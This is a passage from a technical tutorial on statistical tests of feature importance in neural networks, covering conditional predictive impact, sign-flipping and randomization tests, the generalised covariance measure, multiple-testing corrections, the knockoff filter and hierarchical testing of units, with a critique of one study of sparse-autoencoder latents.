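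The t-test assumes that the loss differences are independent, but tokens from one document share a topic and an author. Suppose the 400 examples are really ten tokens from each of 40 documents, and that loss differences within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the overall average is then larger by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The standard error rises to 0.0084, t falls to about 1.4, and the p-value, now with 39 degrees of freedom, rises to about 0.08. Averaging the loss differences within each document and applying the t-test to the 40 averages gives the same result without estimating the correlation. Treating the tokens as independent would produce false alarms in about 16% of experiments instead of 5%.

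Adding tokens from the same documents increases the test's power only a little. An 80% chance of detecting a CPI of 0.012 requires about 120 documents with ten tokens each, and about 86 documents even with unlimited tokens per document.

### Flipping signs

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value without relying on a normal approximation. If the target feature is irrelevant, the labels "original" and "replaced" on an example's two losses are interchangeable, and swapping them flips the sign of Δ_i. The test computes the average Δ_i for all 2ⁿ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as high as the observed one.

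For example, the five loss differences 0.41, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.10 add up to 0.71. Of the 32 combinations of signs, only three have a sum of at least 0.71: the observed one, the one in which all five are positive, and the one in which only 0.05 is negative. The p-value is 3/32, or 0.094. With four examples the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

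With 400 examples there are too many combinations to list, so the researcher samples B of them at random. Watson and Wright recommend adding 1 to both B and the number of sampled averages that are at least as large as the observed average, so that the p-value is never zero. They calculate that 250,000 samples keep the standard error of the p-value at or below 0.001.

For clustered data, the researcher flips the signs of all the loss differences in a document together. The test is exact if the researcher draws the document's replacement values jointly and substitutes them all at once.

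Watson and Wright state the null hypothesis for this test as a claim that no example has a higher loss with the replacement than with the original. Taken literally, this claim is false if even one Δ_i is positive. The test instead requires each Δ_i to have a distribution symmetric about zero.

### Why the false alarm rate holds

This symmetry follows from conditional independence if the replacement is right. Suppose the target feature h is independent of the outcome Y given the reduced set R, and that the researcher draws h̃ from the exact distribution of h given R, ignoring both h and Y. The joint distributions of the original and replaced data are then

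original: p(r) · p(y | r) · p(h | r)

replaced: p(r) · p(y | r) · p(h̃ | r)

The last factor is the same function in both lines, so the two joint distributions are identical. If f is fixed, its loss therefore has the same distribution on the original data as on the replaced data, and E[Δ] = 0. This holds for any fixed predictor, even a very bad one, and for any loss with a finite average.

Given R and Y, h and h̃ are also independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The swap turns Δ into −Δ, so Δ and −Δ have the same distribution. Knockoffs have the same property by definition. If the examples are independent, all 2ⁿ combinations of signs are equally likely, so the sign-flipping test's false alarm rate is at most 5% at any sample size. The t-test's rate is approximately 5%, and the approximation improves as the sample grows.

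A replacement can have the right distribution without being exchangeable with the original. Suppose h is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, regardless of R and Y, and the replacement adds one to each value, except that 2 becomes 0. The replaced values are also equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. If the predictor's loss equals h, the loss differences are 1, 1 and −2. They average zero, but two thirds of them are positive, so with enough data a test that counts positive differences would reject a true null hypothesis.

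According to this proof, a poor predictor reduces the test's power, and a poor replacement weakens its control of Type I error. Watson and Wright warn more broadly that CPI will not in general control Type I error, or have any power, if the knockoffs are poor *or* the model is misspecified. A misspecified model cannot raise the Type I error rate if the replacement is exact, but it can affect that rate if the replacement is flawed, because double robustness protects only predictors that have learned to ignore uninformative features.

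Researchers can also draw several replacements per example and average the resulting losses, which makes the estimate less noisy. The comparison is then between one original loss and an average of many, so the differences are no longer symmetric. The Holdout Randomization Test, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues include in their comparisons, handles this case. It computes the total loss on the original data and on K complete sets of replacements. Its p-value is

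p = (1 + number of replaced totals at or below the original total) / (K + 1)

This is exact under the same assumptions, and the smallest p-value possible with 999 sets is 0.001.

### Dependence that CPI misses

The proof shows that conditional independence implies a CPI of zero. The converse is false, so the predictive null hypothesis is weaker than conditional independence. Suppose the sentiment of a sentence is Y = hR, where h is 1 for a positive adjective and −1 for a negative one, and R is −1 if the sentence contains "not" and 1 otherwise. If h and R are independent and half the sentences contain "not", a predictor that outputs h is right half the time. It is also right half the time when h is replaced with the value for a random adjective, so the CPI is zero, even though h and R together determine Y.

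The predictor may also ignore or misuse the feature, or the loss may not measure the aspect of the outcome that the feature affects. In *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024), Simnacher, Xu and colleagues classify CPI as a prediction-based test and note that such tests often consider only part of the outcome's conditional distribution, such as its mean. If the replacement is exact, rejecting CPI ≤ 0 still implies conditional dependence, but the feature and outcome may be conditionally dependent even when the test doesn't reject.

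The choice of paired test matters here too. Suppose a feature lowers the loss by about 0.01 on 90% of examples and raises it by about 0.2 on the rest. Its CPI is −0.011, so it makes predictions worse on average. But with 400 examples, both the binomial test, which counts positive differences, and the Wilcoxon test, which adds up their ranks, would almost certainly be significant in the positive direction. These results would correctly indicate that the feature and the outcome are conditionally dependent, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the feature is useful. A claim about usefulness calls for the t-test or sign-flipping, since both test the average.

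### What "unbiased" means

Watson and Wright call their estimator unbiased and consistent. For a fixed predictor, it is unbiased because every Δ_i has the CPI as its expected value, so their average does too, even if the examples are correlated. Consistency means that the estimate converges on the CPI as the sample grows. Watson and Wright derive this from a limit on the VC dimension of the class of predictors, which measures how flexible the class is. A frozen network doesn't need this condition because its weights stay the same, so the law of large numbers is enough to show consistency.

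The estimate is therefore right on average for one particular predictor, loss, replacement method and distribution of data, but it may be far from other quantities of interest. If a penalty shrinks a probe's weight from β to 0.8β, the CPI is 1.6β²v, and no amount of test data will bring the estimate closer to the best predictor's 2β²v. In the earlier example, shuffling gave an uninformative feature an expected loss difference of 0.405. The average was an unbiased estimate of that value, which was the wrong quantity to estimate.

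The estimate is also not an unbiased estimate of a causal effect. In the earlier example of two identical coordinates, the estimate for each is exactly zero, although changing either one would change the output. A result from movie reviews is also not an unbiased estimate for legal documents.

### Data the predictor has already seen

The validity proof treats f as fixed, so f must not depend on the test examples. Suppose a probe fitted by least squares includes an irrelevant feature. By chance, this feature will have a small positive or negative correlation with the outcome in the training examples, and the probe will give it a weight of the same sign, so the feature will appear to help on those examples. If a researcher applies the one-sided t-test to the training examples, the false alarm rate in large samples is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even with exact replacement. The rate can be much higher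 for a flexible probe that memorises its training examples. The cpi package allows this kind of in-sample test through an option that turns resampling off.

The simplest solution is to hold out part of the data. When labels are scarce, cross-validation uses them more efficiently. It splits the data into k parts and trains k predictors, each on all but one part. It then computes each example's loss difference with the predictor that was not trained on it. The average of these differences estimates the mean CPI of k slightly different predictors.

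These loss differences are not fully independent, because each example helps to train the predictors used for the others. Exchanging an original value with its replacement would also change those predictors, so the proof for sign-flipping no longer applies. In the least-squares case, twofold cross-validation still has a false alarm rate of 5% in large samples. Watson and Wright found that their results didn't depend on whether they used cross-validation, subsampling, a holdout set or a random forest's out-of-bag examples.

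Every document should stay within a single part of the data, or the probe may recognise its style. A frozen network requires no cross-validation.

### When all the differences are zero

When the predictor ignores the target feature, as with h₂ in the toy network, t is 0/0. The cpi package then returns NA, which according to Wright's manual results from a CPI of zero and is not an error. Sign-flipping gives a p-value of 1 here, because every combination of signs has the same average as the data.

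A network may still use a feature even if every loss difference in the sample is zero. With n independent examples, a researcher can conclude at 95% confidence only that the replacement changes the loss on less than about 3/n of the population, which is 0.75% for 400 examples. Some SAE latents are active on far fewer than 0.75% of tokens, so a random sample of text might never show their effect.

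Having only a few nonzero loss differences is also a problem. If only four of 400 are nonzero, the t-test's normal approximation is unreliable, and sign-flipping can't give a p-value below 1/16. The researcher needs more examples in which the latent or its replacement is active, and can oversample them using a rule that is fixed in advance and depends only on the reduced set. Selecting examples by the latent's own value would change the latent's distribution given the reduced set, so the replacement would no longer match it.

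### No test is valid for every distribution

All these guarantees depend on knowing how the target feature is distributed given the reduced set. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which h and Y are conditionally independent given R. Then, however large the sample, its chance of rejecting is also at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given R, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

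The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose h is 0.73 and R is 0.4182. Appending the digits of h to R, far to the right, gives a new value such as 0.41820000073, which is almost identical to R but has h in its last digits. Once the new value is known, h adds no information about Y, so conditional independence holds. For any test, the digits can be placed far enough to the right that the test behaves almost identically on the original, dependent data and the new, independent data. It must therefore reject as rarely on the dependent data as on the independent data.

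The tiny variations in a redundant layer could hide the target feature in a similar way if a fitted model of h given R misses them.

The theorem has exceptions. If R takes only a few values, a researcher can run an ordinary independence test within each group of examples that share a value. This doesn't help with a layer of activations, where hardly any two examples match. A useful test is also possible when the distribution of h given R is known, which CPI relies on. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists a well-estimated conditional distribution and a smooth one among the other assumptions researchers have used. CPI therefore still needs an assumption, but it is an assumption about the replacement, which the researcher can at least partly check on unlabelled activations.

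Most practical tests have only *pointwise* validity, a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters assumed. For each distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, the false alarm rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, but the sample size this takes can differ between distributions without limit. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that even these tests can't detect every kind of dependence. For any such test, there are dependent distributions for which its power stays arbitrarily close to 5%.

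But pointwise tests can have power against many alternatives. Sutherland constructs one that estimates the strength of dependence on a scale from 0 to 1. It then rejects the null hypothesis at random, with a probability that rises from 5% when the estimate is zero to 100% when it reaches a chosen threshold. If the true strength is half the threshold, the test's power approaches 52.5%. However, its false alarm rate is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

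As Sutherland notes, the ordinary t-test for a mean also has only pointwise validity when the variance is known only to be finite. This affects CPI even with a perfect replacement. Suppose a feature lowers the loss by about 0.01 on 99.9% of examples and raises it by 10 on the remaining 0.1%. Its CPI is slightly negative, but 67% of samples of 400 examples contain none of the rare ones, and the t-test will almost always reject in those samples. Capping the loss on each example limits this problem, but the test is then about the capped loss.

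In practice, estimation errors are probably a bigger worry than hidden digits. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that Shah and Peters' construction doesn't seem to explain why popular tests so often fail. Studying a kernel-based test, they instead emphasise errors in the estimated relationships with the conditioning variables. For CPI, the corresponding weak point is the model that generates the replacement.

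### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters proposed the generalised covariance measure (GCM), the statistic that CUTTIE uses, which requires much less than a full model of h given R. It multiplies the errors of the two regressions, one for h and one for Y, for each example:

P_i = (h_i − predicted h_i) × (Y_i − predicted Y_i)

The GCM is the average of the P_i divided by its standard error. If h and Y are conditionally independent, the two errors are uncorrelated, and in large samples the GCM has a standard normal distribution. A value far from zero in either direction is evidence of dependence.

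The test tolerates fairly large errors in both regressions because it only requires the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the true conditional means, to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 examples and variables of variance 1, mean squared errors well below 0.01 in both regressions would be enough. CPI with an exact draw needs the whole conditional distribution of h, including its spread and shape, but doesn't require a regression for Y.

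The GCM also remains valid when the spread of the variables depends on R. Shah and Peters give the example of h = R·N₁ and Y = R·N₂, where R, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. h and Y are independent given R, but both tend to be far from zero when R is. Standard tests of partial correlation have the wrong false alarm rate on such data, whereas the GCM corrects for this by using the standard deviation of the products. Activations often follow this pattern, since a latent may vary widely in one context and be zero in another.

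However, the GCM detects dependence only when the average conditional covariance, E[Cov(h, Y | R)], is nonzero. In the example with "not", the covariance is 1 for plain sentences and −1 for negated ones, so it averages to zero and the GCM has no power.

CPI has the same limitation when the predictor is linear in the target feature. Under squared error, CPI = 2 E[Cov(Y, f | R)], so for f = wh + b(R) the CPI is 2w times the quantity the GCM estimates. CPI's advantage over the GCM comes from nonlinear predictors, which can respond to other patterns.

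The GCM is therefore the better choice for a claim about encoding if the relationship is roughly linear and the distribution of h given R is hard to imitate. It does not test whether a network uses h, since neither regression involves the network. Replacing h with the network's output f gives a variant that does. This variant estimates E[Cov(Y, f | R)], which is half the frozen network's CPI under squared error. For a yes-or-no label under cross-entropy, using the network's log-odds gives the CPI itself. The variant needs no replacement values and is two-sided, so it can also detect harmful use. However, the researcher must be able to predict both the output and the label well from the reduced set.

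### Error rates and power in simulations

Watson and Wright checked CPI on 10,000 simulated datasets with 1,000 examples each. The features were jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. Their effects on the outcome ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, so every tenth feature was irrelevant. In the linear version, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. In the nonlinear version, each feature counted as 1 if it was in the middle half of its distribution and −1 otherwise. As predictors, they used linear or logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and a small neural network.

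CPI kept the false alarm rate at the intended 5% with all four predictors, for both numerical and categorical outcomes. For numerical outcomes, its power reached 100% in every setting except when the linear model was fitted to nonlinear data. This misspecified model lost power without causing extra false alarms, which agrees with the proof. For categorical outcomes, the Fisher test had slightly more power than the t-test, and cross-entropy generally gave more power than counting misclassifications.

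They then compared CPI with the GCM, LOCO and a nonparametric version of ANOVA, which divides the explained variance among the features. The results below are for numerical outcomes with ten features and 1,000 examples each for training and testing.

| Test | False alarms | Power on linear data | Power on nonlinear data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | Controlled in every setting | Higher than LOCO and ANOVA | Highest |
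| GCM | Controlled in every setting | Highest | Almost zero |
| LOCO | Often below 5%, but too many with the neural network on nonlinear data | Lower than CPI | Lower than CPI |
| ANOVA | Up to 100% with random forests | Lower than CPI | Lower than CPI |

The GCM could not have done well on the nonlinear data, because each feature's effect is the same at x and −x and the features' joint distribution is also symmetric. The average conditional covariance is therefore exactly zero for every feature. The comparison shows that the GCM can miss nonlinear dependence entirely, but it would have had some power if the relationship had been less symmetric.

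In the linear case, LOCO has a low false alarm rate because fitting a weight for an irrelevant feature adds a little error, so the predictor with the feature does slightly worse on new data than the one without it. For least squares with training and test sets of equal size, a one-sided t-test on the LOCO differences rejects in about 2.5% of large-sample experiments instead of the nominal 5%.

A more important limitation is that Watson and Wright generated normally distributed features and used knockoffs designed for normal distributions, so their simulations tested CPI under nearly ideal conditions for the replacement. The simulations are good evidence that the t-test works with imperfect predictors, but they don't show how often it gives false positives with imperfect replacements, which are the greater risk for activations.

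### More recent comparisons

In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared conditional replacement with LOCO on linear data with 100 correlated features. Conditional replacement had the most power. Every method kept the type I error rate within 5% except a version of LOCO that evaluates the models with and without the feature on separate halves of the data. In their breast cancer experiment, conditional replacement with a Wilcoxon test made discoveries while controlling the error rate, but tests that deliberately inflate the standard error made none.

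The *Semi-knockoffs* paper by Reyero Lobo and colleagues added randomization tests to the comparison, using 300 examples, 50 features and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The Holdout Randomization Test controlled false alarms but was noticeably less powerful than methods that don't hold out data. The distilled randomization test is faster. It first predicts the outcome from the reduced set, then checks whether the target feature explains what is left. It had little power when a relevant feature was strongly correlated with an irrelevant one, because the first step removed most of the signal. Holding out data reduces power less for a frozen language model, since researchers can usually collect far more than 300 examples.

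These experiments used 50 repetitions. For any single irrelevant feature, an estimated false alarm rate of 5% therefore has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a true rate of 10% could easily go unnoticed. Watson and Wright used 10,000 repetitions, which gives a standard error of 0.2 points.

Neither comparison includes conditional replacement with an ordinary t-test. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this combination invalid because, they argue, the variance of the loss differences vanishes for an irrelevant feature, so the normal approximation fails. A probe's weight on such a feature shrinks towards zero as it gets more training data. But with exact replacement and separate test data, this shrinkage alone doesn't invalidate the test. When the weight is already small, halving it roughly halves both the average loss difference and its standard error, so t stays about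 the same.

The objection is more serious when the replacement comes from an estimated model, because the resulting bias may shrink more slowly than the standard error, and t can then move away from zero. A frozen network's weights are fixed, so if the network uses the feature at all, the variance doesn't vanish with more data. The bias from a flawed replacement also remains.

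## Testing many features, and features found in the same data

The 5% error rate from the previous section applies to one test of one feature, but researchers usually screen many. If 100 of the 32,768 latents in Enkhbayar's dictionary were informative and a test at the 5% level found all 100, it would also flag about 1,633 uninformative ones, so 94% of the significant latents would be false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that even in a language model with random weights, some activations correlate with sentiment labels at p < 0.05 without correction for the number of tests.

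### Error rates for a list of features

Suppose a researcher runs m tests, of which R reject, and V of those rejections are false. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, covers two common error rates for the resulting list:

- The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection, P(V ≥ 1).
- The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of rejections that are false, E[V/R], where V/R counts as zero if nothing is rejected. The share V/R in a particular experiment is the *false discovery proportion*.

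Controlling the FWER suits a short list in which every entry supports a separate claim, while controlling the FDR suits screening, where a few wrong entries are acceptable because someone will examine the list further.

The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which uses a cutoff of α/m for every p-value. Holm's method improves on it by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the FDR at level q. It finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most kq/m, then rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are ten tests, α and q are both 5%, and the four p-values missing from this table are all above 0.15.

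| Rank | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni rejects one hypothesis, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg five. The third p-value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff, but the method still rejects that hypothesis because the fifth p-value is below its own cutoff.

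With 32,768 latents, the Bonferroni cutoff is about 0.0000015. Detecting a given CPI with 80% probability then takes about five times as many examples as in a single test at the 5% level. If Benjamini-Hochberg rejects 1,000 hypotheses, its cutoff is 0.0015, a thousand times higher. Tests that estimate p-values by random sampling also need enough samples to produce such small values. Sign-flipping needs at least 655,359 random sign patterns to reach the Bonferroni cutoff, so the 250,000 that Watson and Wright consider sufficient for one test could never give a significant result at that cutoff.

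Holm's method is valid under any dependence between the tests. Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the FDR only if the p-values are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence. CPI p-values for different latents are not independent, because they use the same examples and subtract the same original losses. *Panning for Gold* notes that the FDR usually stays below its target anyway, but the false discovery proportion can vary greatly. For example, suppose 100 uninformative features are so similar that they always have the same p-value. At a 10% target, Benjamini-Hochberg rejects all 100 in a tenth of experiments and none in the rest. The FDR is then exactly 10%, even though every discovery is false in the experiments that report any.

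Watson and Wright used Holm's method for the 13 predictors of house prices and Benjamini-Hochberg for the 2,609 gene sets. Of the gene sets, 660 passed, compared with 137 and 74 for two popular methods based on marginal associations at the same FDR. They point out that this is surprising because a conditional test has a stricter standard. CPI may have picked up effects that the other methods miss, or the knockoffs for 13,064 genes may have been inaccurate, since they came from only 94 samples. Benjamini-Hochberg can't distinguish these explanations because it takes the p-values as given. If inaccurate knockoffs make the p-values too small, the corrected list will contain too many false discoveries.

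### The knockoff filter

The knockoff filter controls the FDR without p-values. Barber and Candès introduced it in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), and *Panning for Gold* extended it to the kind of knockoffs that CPI uses. The researcher fits one model to all the real features and all their knockoffs, then computes for each feature

W_j = |coefficient of feature j| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

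A large positive W_j suggests that the real feature is informative. If a feature is uninformative, exchanging it with its knockoff changes nothing except the sign of W_j, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features at or below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative features are at or above t. The version called knockoff+ adds one to this estimate and uses the smallest threshold t for which

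(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

It then selects every feature with W_j ≥ t.

To see why this controls the FDR, let M⁺ be the number of uninformative features at or above t, and M⁻ the number at or below −t. The false discovery proportion equals

M⁺/(1 + M⁻) × (1 + M⁻)/(number selected)

The threshold is chosen so that the second factor is at most q. The first factor can be well above 1 in a single experiment, but it is at most 1 on average, as *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) explains in a short version of the standard proof. The FDR is therefore at most q.

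The proof requires the signs of the uninformative features' statistics to be independent fair coin flips, given the sizes of all the statistics. Watson and Wright describe this condition as symmetry about zero, but *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) stresses that it is not enough for each statistic to be symmetric on its own. Suppose the statistics of 100 uninformative features always share the same sign, which is positive half the time. Each statistic is symmetric about zero, but in half of all experiments all the statistics are positive and the filter selects all 100 features. The FDR is therefore 50% for any target from 1% to 50%.

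The filter also has to select either no features or at least ten when q = 0.1, because the numerator is never below 1. When q = 0.05 the minimum is 20, so it could not select any of the 13 house-price predictors.

A frozen network has no inputs for the knockoffs, so it has no coefficients to compare. If a researcher used each latent's average loss difference as W_j instead, the proof would no longer apply. Exchanging one latent with its knockoff would change the original loss, which is used to compute every other latent's loss difference, so the signs would not necessarily be independent. For frozen networks, applying Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to CPI p-values is safer.

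### CPI compared with the filter

Watson and Wright compared the two approaches on simulated data with 300 observations and 1,000 normally distributed features, 60 of which affected the outcome. Both approaches used the lasso. For CPI, they fitted it to the real features with ten-fold cross-validation and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the p-values. For the filter, they fitted it to the real features and knockoffs together, for a total of 2,000 inputs. The target FDR was 10%, and they repeated each setting 10,000 times.

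With uncorrelated features, CPI did better than the filter at every effect size. The filter did better only when the correlation between neighbouring features was above 0.5. Both methods generally kept the FDR at or below 10%, although the filter's FDR was slightly higher when effects were small.

Activations are often strongly correlated, so this comparison gives some reason to prefer the filter for a linear probe with many candidate features. However, the simulations used normally distributed features and few examples, unlike most interpretability work.

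### Features found in the test data

A researcher can count 32,768 tests and correct for them, but correcting for the choice of a probe direction is harder because training searches over infinitely many directions. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe by least squares to a layer of 512 units, using 4,096 examples with random labels. The probe's output will explain about 512/4,096 = 12.5% of the variance in those labels, which is a correlation of about 0.35. An ordinary test of that correlation on the same examples gives a t-statistic of about 24, even though the expected correlation on new examples is zero.

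Using the test labels to find a feature is a separate problem from testing a predictor on its own training data. The feature then depends on those labels, although the frozen network's weights don't. Even an exact replacement doesn't help, because the feature was chosen to match chance patterns in this sample.

To avoid testing features on the same data used to find them, the researcher can divide the examples into a discovery sample and a test sample, keeping each document in only one. On the discovery sample, the researcher can train probes, rank latents, choose groups and inspect examples without restriction. The researcher then fixes the target features, the design and the reduced set before computing the loss differences on the test sample. If the results suggest a better feature, testing it requires new data.

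Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for the final tests, but it also makes the correction less strict, because only the features tested on the test sample count towards it. Narrowing 32,768 latents to 20 on the discovery sample raises the Bonferroni cutoff from 0.0000015 to 0.0025. The final tests then need only about 44% as many examples for the same power, so half the data is enough if the 20 include the right latents.

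Selecting features without looking at the outcome is less risky. For example, a researcher can keep the most active latents without biasing a test of whether they help predict sentiment labels. But if the outcome is the next token, the text contains the outcomes, so it is better to test on text that the SAE was not trained on. Statisticians have developed *post-selection inference*, which computes p-values that account for how the features were selected. According to *Panning for Gold*, this work relies heavily on assuming that the outcome is normally distributed given the features.

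In their study of SAE latents, Guo and colleagues chose candidates on 7,063 prompts, applying Benjamini-Hochberg within each task, and used a separate 1,755 prompts to measure the effects of interventions. Among the latents that passed, the effect of a small change to the latent was typically only 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the coefficient of a linear probe fitted to the same latent. Separate samples and an FDR correction reduced the risk of chance associations, but an association still doesn't measure what happens when the latent changes.

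### Enkhbayar's 129 latents

Enkhbayar applied the knockoff+ filter to the 512 most active latents, using 4,096 labelled sentences from movie reviews. The model was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on these latents and their knockoffs, 1,024 inputs in all. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed.

These figures determine how many latents had strongly negative statistics. If N latents were at or below −0.158, the threshold rule requires (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1, so N is at most 11. Barring ties, N is also at least 11, because with ten or fewer the rule would still have held at the next smaller value of |W_j|, and the filter would have used that value as its threshold. The estimated false discovery proportion is therefore 12/129, or 9.3%.

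The FDR is an average over repetitions of the experiment and doesn't limit the share of false positives in any one list. It therefore doesn't support the statement "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which Enkhbayar says researchers can report. A rough calculation shows how much the number of false positives could vary. When the statistics are ordered from the largest |W_j| to the smallest, the threshold comes just before the twelfth negative one. Suppose that all the negative statistics belong to uninformative latents, and that each uninformative latent's statistic is independently as likely to be positive as negative. The number of false positives before the twelfth negative then has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. There is a 42% chance of at least 13 false positives, which is more than 10% of the list, and about a 5% chance of at least 21, or 16%.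 A claim about a particular list requires a method that limits the false discovery proportion itself with a chosen probability, and Hemerik describes such methods.

Even the average depends on the quality of the knockoffs. According to the abstract, the guarantee relies on a normal approximation to the latents' distribution, but the list of contributions includes "no assumptions about feature independence or normality". The latents are far from normal. Those ranked third and eighth are active on only 5.2% and 6.5% of sentences and zero on the rest, whereas a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero. A latent that adds nothing beyond the others might still beat its copy more than half the time, because its on-off pattern can stand in for a nonlinear effect of other latents in a way the copy can't. If such latents beat their copies 60% of the time, the odds of a positive sign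 would be 1.5 to 1, and the 10% limit on the FDR would become 15%.

About half of all uninformative latents should have negative statistics, and the filter uses these to estimate its errors. The most negative statistics, which range from −0.297 to −0.445, therefore don't support Enkhbayar's description of those latents as "actively misleading for the task". W_j can't detect a misleading latent because it compares the absolute sizes of two coefficients. A latent that strongly predicts the opposite of its apparent meaning would have a large positive W_j. By contrast, a clearly negative CPI in a frozen network does indicate harmful use.

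Failing to pass the threshold doesn't show that a latent is uninformative, so the filter doesn't establish the further claim that only about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were negative or zero. If an uninformative latent's statistic is equally likely to be positive or negative, at most about 180 of the positive statistics should come from uninformative latents. That leaves at least about 152 informative latents, or 30% of the total. This estimate has the same weakness as the filter, since poor knockoffs could also produce an excess of positive statistics.

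Each "real" latent is informative only relative to the other 511 in the study, which leaves out the dictionary's remaining 32,256 latents. A latent may therefore pass because it is correlated with one of those left out. The study also uses a lasso, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that when activations are correlated, this kind of penalty can select a small set of neurons that predicts well but is not unique. It recommends checking for collinearity and directly measuring how much the selected sets overlap between datasets. Enkhbayar used one dataset and one random seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 latents would pass again with new random knockoffs.

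The study's other evidence is weaker. The filter selects latents with large statistics, so the statistics of selected and rejected latents would differ greatly even without any signal. The study presents this standardised difference (Cohen's d), which is 1.79, as a sign of genuine signal, but the top quarter of a set of random normal numbers differs from the rest by about 2.7 by the same formula. The study also reports an accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the training sentences. An unpenalised linear model with 1,024 inputs could fit random labels for 4,096 sentences with an accuracy of about 72%, although the lasso penalty would lower that figure.

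The result is still useful as a screen, because it provides reasonable evidence that many active latents in this layer contain information about sentiment that the other active latents lack. The outcome was a human label, so the evidence comes from a fitted-probe design, and Enkhbayar acknowledges in the discussion that the association "does not necessarily imply causal importance". A good next step would be to run a frozen-network CPI test on these 129 latents with new sentences.

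### Testing a tree of units

The filter selects latents individually, so it can miss a concept that several redundant latents share. CUTTIE, the method from *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, tests groups of units as well as single ones and controls the FWER across all of them.

It first builds a tree by clustering units with strongly correlated scores. The whole layer is at the top, single units are at the bottom, and each cluster in between splits into two smaller ones. Testing starts at the top and continues into a cluster only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for that cluster, which is that its units carry no information about the outcome beyond the rest of the layer. For a cluster C of |C| units in a layer of M units, the cutoff is

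p ≤ α × |C|/M

In a layer of 32 units with α = 0.05, the significance threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a cluster of eight, 0.0031 for a pair and 0.0016 for a single unit.

The cutoffs work because of the order of the tests. A cluster is null if its null hypothesis is true, and a null cluster is maximal if no larger null cluster contains it. CUTTIE must reject a maximal null cluster before it can make any other false rejection. Maximal null clusters don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M, and their cutoffs add up to at most α. The probability of any false rejection is therefore at most α, however strongly the tests depend on each other.

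This argument requires only a valid p-value for each cluster and a tree that doesn't depend on the test data. CUTTIE therefore uses one sample to train the network, another to build the tree and a third to run the tests. The cutoff for single units is the same as under Bonferroni, and all the clusters that contain them must be rejected first, so the tree doesn't help find them. But it lets CUTTIE report a cluster when the data can't separate its members.

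### Activation scores and relevance scores

In the earlier simulation with 32 DNA-pattern units, activation scores identify the informative units whether or not the network uses them, while relevance scores identify only the eight that are both informative and used. A rejection based on activation scores is therefore evidence only about encoding, while one based on relevance scores is also evidence about use.

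Across 200 repetitions of each setting, the FWER stayed close to 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. When the units were independent and matched their patterns exactly, CUTTIE found nearly all the right clusters with 2,000 or more sequences. The units with the largest average scores included at least one wrong unit in almost every repetition. They included only about half of the right ones, however much data was available, because the size of a score doesn't depend on the outcome.

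In a linear output layer, a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by its weight. An unused unit therefore has a relevance of zero on every input, and CUTTIE removes it before testing. In the toy network with four features, the relevance scores are h₁, 0, 0.5h₃ and −0.5h₄. With enough data, a test of these scores would select h₁ and h₄, because both are informative and the network uses both. But the network uses h₄ with the wrong sign, and the frozen-network CPI of h₄ is −1. A significant relevance test therefore supports the claim that the network encodes and uses a feature, but not that using it helps.

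Removing unused units also makes the reduced set smaller. In one version of the simulation, four shortcut patterns tended to appear in the same sequences as patterns that affect the outcome but whose units the network doesn't use. The relevance scores of those unused units were zero, so the test could not hold them fixed. With at least 2,000 sequences, CUTTIE selected the four shortcuts. These rejections were correct for the hypothesis it tested, because the shortcuts carried information that the other used units lacked, even though their patterns had no effect on the outcome. With activation scores, the unused units stay in the reduced set, and rejecting the hypothesis for any of these shortcuts would count as an error.

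### The zebrafish network

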